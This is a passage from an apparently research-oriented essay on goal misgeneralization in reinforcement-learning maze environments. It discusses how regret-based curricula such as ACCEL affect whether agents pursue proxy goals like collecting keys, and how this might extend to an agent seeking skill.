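- **Cheese in the Corner.** A mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese is usually on a dish, which can be anywhere. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal gives value to keys as well as chests.

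Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone. When training levels were drawn at random, agents pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless that share was at least about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. These thresholds depend on the environment and the amount of training, so they don't conflict with the 2% that was enough in CoinRun.

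Choosing levels by regret lowered the threshold in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods prevented the problem when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL, the method that edits levels, gave the best results of any method when it used the exact regret, which the researchers could calculate for these small mazes. It worked well in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. It could work even with no distinguishing levels to start from, if its edits could create some.

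In practice a teacher has to estimate regret. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than drawing levels at random when it used the common estimate, the best return seen on a level minus the current average. With only three chests on a level, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck, so the best return it has seen may be far below what is possible. Distinguishing levels then appear to have little regret, so the teacher doesn't favour them. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by producing more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured.

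It therefore matters that the teacher selects levels by regret and estimates regret accurately. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used teachers that selected levels with the lowest return instead, the teachers' stores quickly filled with levels on which the agent scored nothing. Agents then did badly on all kinds of levels.

### More keys than the agent can use

Keys and Chests bears most directly on the fallback thesis that only a progress reward can make seeking intrinsic. A key earns no reward and is useful only for opening a chest. Skill plays the same role for an agent that needs it to earn task reward later.

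In the original version by Langosco and colleagues, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it could use only half the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

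Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they offered more frequent feedback than chests and were still a good guide to reward in training. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents that did badly on levels with many keys also carried more keys. Whether this happened depended on how often such levels occurred in training and how the teacher chose among them.

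Training did little to correct this habit when levels with many keys were rare. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour that delays a chest by 20 steps lowers the chest's value by only about 2%. If such a detour is wasteful on one level in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.02%. A longer detour could make the agent miss a chest entirely, since episodes end after 128 steps, but that would also be rare.

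An agent can thus keep seeking something past the point where it is useful, without any reward for the thing itself. Seeking keys in this way meets the behavioural definition of intrinsic seeking.

### From keys to capability

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example in which practising B eventually makes task D possible. The agent does best by repeating A if it has five attempts left, and by practising B seven times and then doing D if it has twenty. The table shows the regret of three habits, assuming the agent can see how many attempts it has left.

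| Habit | Regret with 5 attempts | Regret with 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always starts by practising B | 2.25 | 0 |
| Always repeats A | 0 | 11.2 |
| Practises B only when there is time to use the skill | 0 | 0 |

Short episodes are the distinguishing levels for an agent that always practises, and random draws may include too few of them to remove the habit. A teacher that measured regret accurately would give this agent short episodes until it stopped practising in them, and would give the agent that always repeats A long episodes until that agent learned to practise. A regret-based curriculum could therefore encourage an agent to seek skill where skill is useful and discourage it elsewhere, even though the agent was rewarded only for the tasks.

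This is a prediction from the theorems and the maze results, and it might not hold. A network can easily learn to head for keys because they are visible and look the same in every maze, but an increase in competence has no fixed appearance, so an agent might learn to seek something easier to detect instead. Because the mazes tested a simple proxy, their results are better evidence about tools, recipes and other visible aids than about capability in general.

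How soon the reward comes also matters. A key brings reward within the same short episode, and so does a skill that the agent learns and uses within one episode. If a skill takes many episodes to learn, the reward comes too late for the choice to practise it to get much credit, so task reward would be unlikely to create a tendency to practise it, whatever the mix of tasks.

The size of the loss may also differ. Extra keys usually delayed a reward by a few steps, whereas practising B means giving up 0.65 on the first attempt. A larger loss gives training more opportunity to remove a useless habit, so an excessive preference for practice might survive only if distinguishing episodes were even rarer than the preference for keys required.

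An experiment could test this by replacing the keys with recipes that an agent with memory has to discover. Most training episodes would leave time to use every recipe, but a small share would not. If the agent still gave up easy rewards for recipes it had no time to use, and did so less as that share increased, the result for keys would extend to at least one kind of capability.
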